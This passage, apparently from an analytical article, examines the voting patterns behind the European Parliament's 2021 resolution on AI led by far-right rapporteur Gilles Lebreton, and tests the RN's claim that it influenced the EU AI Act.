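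|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebreton, ID | Artificial intelligence | 364 | 274 | 52 | 40% |
| Zarzalejos, EPP | European Arrest Warrant | 444 | 139 | 106 | 20% |
| Pignedoli, no group | Application of EU law | 504 | 123 | 61 | 18% |
| Løkkegaard, Renew | Free movement of services | 462 | 120 | 108 | 17% |
| McAllister, EPP | Foreign and security policy | 340 | 100 | 245 | 15% |
| Melbārde, ECR | Cultural heritage | 644 | 18 | 27 | 3% |
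| Gieseke, EPP | Transport networks | 657 | 8 | 25 | 1% |

Pignedoli's report, the other Legal Affairs file without a debate, met less than half as much opposition as Lebreton's, although she belonged to no political group. But monitoring how states apply EU law is a much less emotive subject than killer robots, so the choice of rapporteur alone can't explain the gap.

McAllister's report got fewer votes in favour than Lebreton's, and parts of it were just as contested. For example, S&D requested a separate vote on a reference to countries "in which illegal mass migration originates", and members kept it by only 344 votes to 324. In the final vote, though, most members who didn't support McAllister's report abstained, whereas most who didn't support Lebreton's voted against it.

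This is some evidence that Lebreton's party mattered, since voting against a report distances members from its rapporteur more clearly than abstaining does. The limits on amending his report may also explain the difference, because they gave his critics fewer chances to win changes that would make abstaining acceptable. Groups could amend McAllister's report, and Parliament adopted two S&D amendments to it by more than 500 votes each.

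AI itself was not a divisive subject. In May 2022, Parliament adopted a broad AI resolution by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. The rapporteur was Axel Voss of the EPP. The European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* summarises the resolution. In March 2026, Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Le droit d'auteur et l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2026).

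Neither the 2022 resolution nor the 2026 vote is a close match for Lebreton's report. In the 2022 resolution, members expressed concern about military research on autonomous weapons, but Parliament's summary mentions no conditions under which states could use them. The 2026 vote was in a different Parliament and on a subject far from warfare. The three AI reports that Parliament took up in October 2020 dealt mainly with ethics, liability and intellectual property. A better comparison would be an uncontroversial report by another ID member. If it had met similar opposition, there would be a much stronger case that the text of Lebreton's report was not the main reason members opposed it.

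#### Support from outside the far right

Lebreton's party may have affected the votes against the report, but it did not stop members of other groups from voting for it. ID, the ECR and the members without a group had 159 members between them in the vote on international talks the day before. Even if all of them had supported the report, about 205 of its 364 votes would have come from the EPP, Renew, S&D, the Greens and The Left. A strict cordon, under which those groups never support a text led by the far right, can't have been in force.

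Texts that ID wrote itself did much worse. Its alternative motion on cultural heritage got 90 votes, 73 of them from ID, and three of the other 17 members later said they had meant to vote against. ID also tabled 18 amendments to Pignedoli's report. Seventeen failed, and one passed by 309 votes to 259. Members seem to have treated a committee report with an ID rapporteur differently from a proposal by ID, although some of ID's proposals would probably have failed whichever group had proposed them.

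### Who had lost the votes on wording?

Groups, like individual members, had less reason to object to the text if they had won the votes on its wording. The European Parliament's roll calls of 19 January show the losing groups for at least nine of the twelve votes, from paragraph 22 to paragraph 50.

S&D, the Greens and The Left lost the most important votes on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), so members who wanted a complete ban were defeated on the central point. In those votes, 250 of the three groups' members voted to delete the sentence allowing LAWS as a last resort, and 249 voted to delete the paragraph on authorisation procedures. The groups were more successful on independent audits, and S&D and the Greens also helped to keep the paragraphs on the arms race and on enforcing non-proliferation rules.

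The text alone could therefore explain most of the 274 votes against, if most came from these three groups. Their votes can't show whether the rapporteur also mattered to them.

The EPP also lost several votes. Most of its members tried to delete the passage on audits and the paragraph on enforcement, and 179 tried to delete the paragraph on the arms race. Any of them who then voted for the report accepted wording they had opposed, from a rapporteur whose group they had helped to keep out of committee posts, so evidently neither objection decided their vote.

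Renew is the most informative group because it was on the winning side in all nine votes. A Renew member who then opposed the whole report had less reason to object to the disputed wording than a Green or EPP member did, so Lebreton's party would be a more plausible explanation for that member's vote.

Stéphane Séjourné, a French member of Renew, comes close to this pattern. He voted against the report in committee in December but voted in plenary to keep all nine passages. Three of the four members who opposed the report in committee were French: Séjourné, Pascal Durand and Emmanuel Maurel. The RN was a major opponent of their parties at home, which gave them a reason to deny it a success. Members from other countries may not have felt that reason as strongly.

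This is suggestive, but only four members voted against the report in committee. Maurel had his own objections to the text, and Durand voted to delete the paragraph on the arms race. Séjourné may simply have followed his group's line in January.

Lebreton's own group split over the disputed last-resort sentence, which makes it harder to treat the sentence as a far-right position. Of the 73 ID members who voted or abstained on it, 39, mostly Italians and Germans, voted to delete it, 32, including Lebreton, voted to keep it, and two abstained. The sentence survived because every Renew member who voted, and all but one from the EPP, supported it. Someone who opposed the report because of that sentence was disagreeing with the EPP and Renew at least as much as with the RN.

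### Who claimed the success?

The RN claimed the result as its own. Lebreton's press release of 21 January announced that Parliament had "definitively adopted" the RN report on AI. He expected the report to influence the EU's future AI rules, according to *European Parliament's Report on Artificial Intelligence*.

"Definitively" is accurate in that the procedure was over, but it makes a non-binding resolution sound like a law. Calling the text the RN's report leaves out the other committees' contributions and the fact that Lebreton and the rest of the RN had voted to delete two passages that stayed in.

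The European Parliament press release gave Lebreton's political group and country as "ID, FR", but did not name the RN or describe ID as far-right. The Defense Post called him the rapporteur and mentioned neither his group nor his party. Readers of the defence press might therefore not have known that the RN was involved, though a French voter reading the party's own statement would have learned that it had won in Brussels.

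The cordon is partly meant to prevent this kind of success by keeping the far right out of positions that make it look like an ordinary governing force. Parliament gave Lebreton such a position and then described him as it would any other rapporteur. That was fair to a member doing his job, but it also gave his party something to advertise.

### Did the report influence the AI Act?

Lebreton said the report would help "prepare the Commission's legislative proposal" on AI. The timing seems to support his claim, because the Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, three months after the vote. On the same day it published *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a policy paper on its wider plans.

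But the Commission had decided to legislate well before January. Didier Reynders, the justice commissioner, confirmed on 14 October 2020 that the Commission intended to do so as early as 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems*. The Legal Affairs Committee had not yet voted on Lebreton's report, so the report could at most have influenced the contents of the proposal.

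The Commission's formal reply is no evidence that having a far-right member lead the file mattered. It is dated 9 July 2021, eleven weeks after the proposal. Its reference number, SP(2021)223, also appears in Parltrack's file on a resolution about tax havens from the same plenary session. The Commission probably answered several resolutions in one document, so the existence of a reply doesn't show how seriously it took this one.

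The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, overlaps with some of the resolution's demands.

| Subject | What the resolution asked for | What the AI Act did |
|---|---|---|
| Military uses | Meaningful human control, a ban on "killer robots" and conditions for using LAWS | Left out AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Social scoring | A ban on mass scoring by public authorities | Banned certain harmful forms of scoring, by public and private bodies |
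| Facial recognition | An assessment of a moratorium, and possibly a moratorium | Banned real-time identification by police in public spaces, with exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack |
| Deepfakes | A duty on makers to label them as not original | A duty to disclose that AI made or altered the material |

The AI Act doesn't regulate military AI, which took up the most space in Lebreton's report. He had presented the military as one of the main areas where the EU needed a legal response, so his claim fails on that subject. He might not have minded, since leaving the military out also protects the member states' powers.

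Social scoring is the closest match, but that doesn't establish that the resolution influenced the Commission. Lebreton's passage on it came from the Civil Liberties Committee's opinion, drafted by a member of the ECR. If the Commission did take the idea from this resolution, the credit would belong mainly to that committee. Parliament also returned to the subject in 2022, during negotiations on the AI Act, and opposed public funding for mass surveillance and social scoring systems.

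Other reports arguably anticipated the AI Act's basic design more closely than Lebreton's did. In October 2020, Ibán García del Blanco of S&D proposed checks on the riskiest AI systems before they could be used and a full list of high-risk sectors and uses, as Agence Europe reported. The AI Act similarly places its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on listed high-risk uses. Lebreton's report was mostly about international law and state authority.

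The January resolution went further on facial recognition than Parliament had gone a few months before. In October 2020, members rejected an amendment from The Left's group for a moratorium in open public spaces. In January they agreed to ask the Commission to consider one, after an assessment. But the AI Act contains no general moratorium, and its ban on real-time identification is narrower in some ways than the moratorium Parliament had asked the Commission to consider. For instance, it doesn't cover police searches of recorded footage in the same way.

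There is little sign that others later avoided the resolution because of Lebreton's party. The OECD's database of AI policies includes it, under the entry *Resolution on AI* (2025), alongside initiatives from governments and international organisations. The database covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, so inclusion isn't evidence of influence.

On 16 June 2026, Parliament approved changes to the AI Act, including a new timetable for applying it, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Patriots, the RN's current group, thought the changes did not simplify the rules enough. Five years earlier, the RN had celebrated a report that called for more rules on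 AI.
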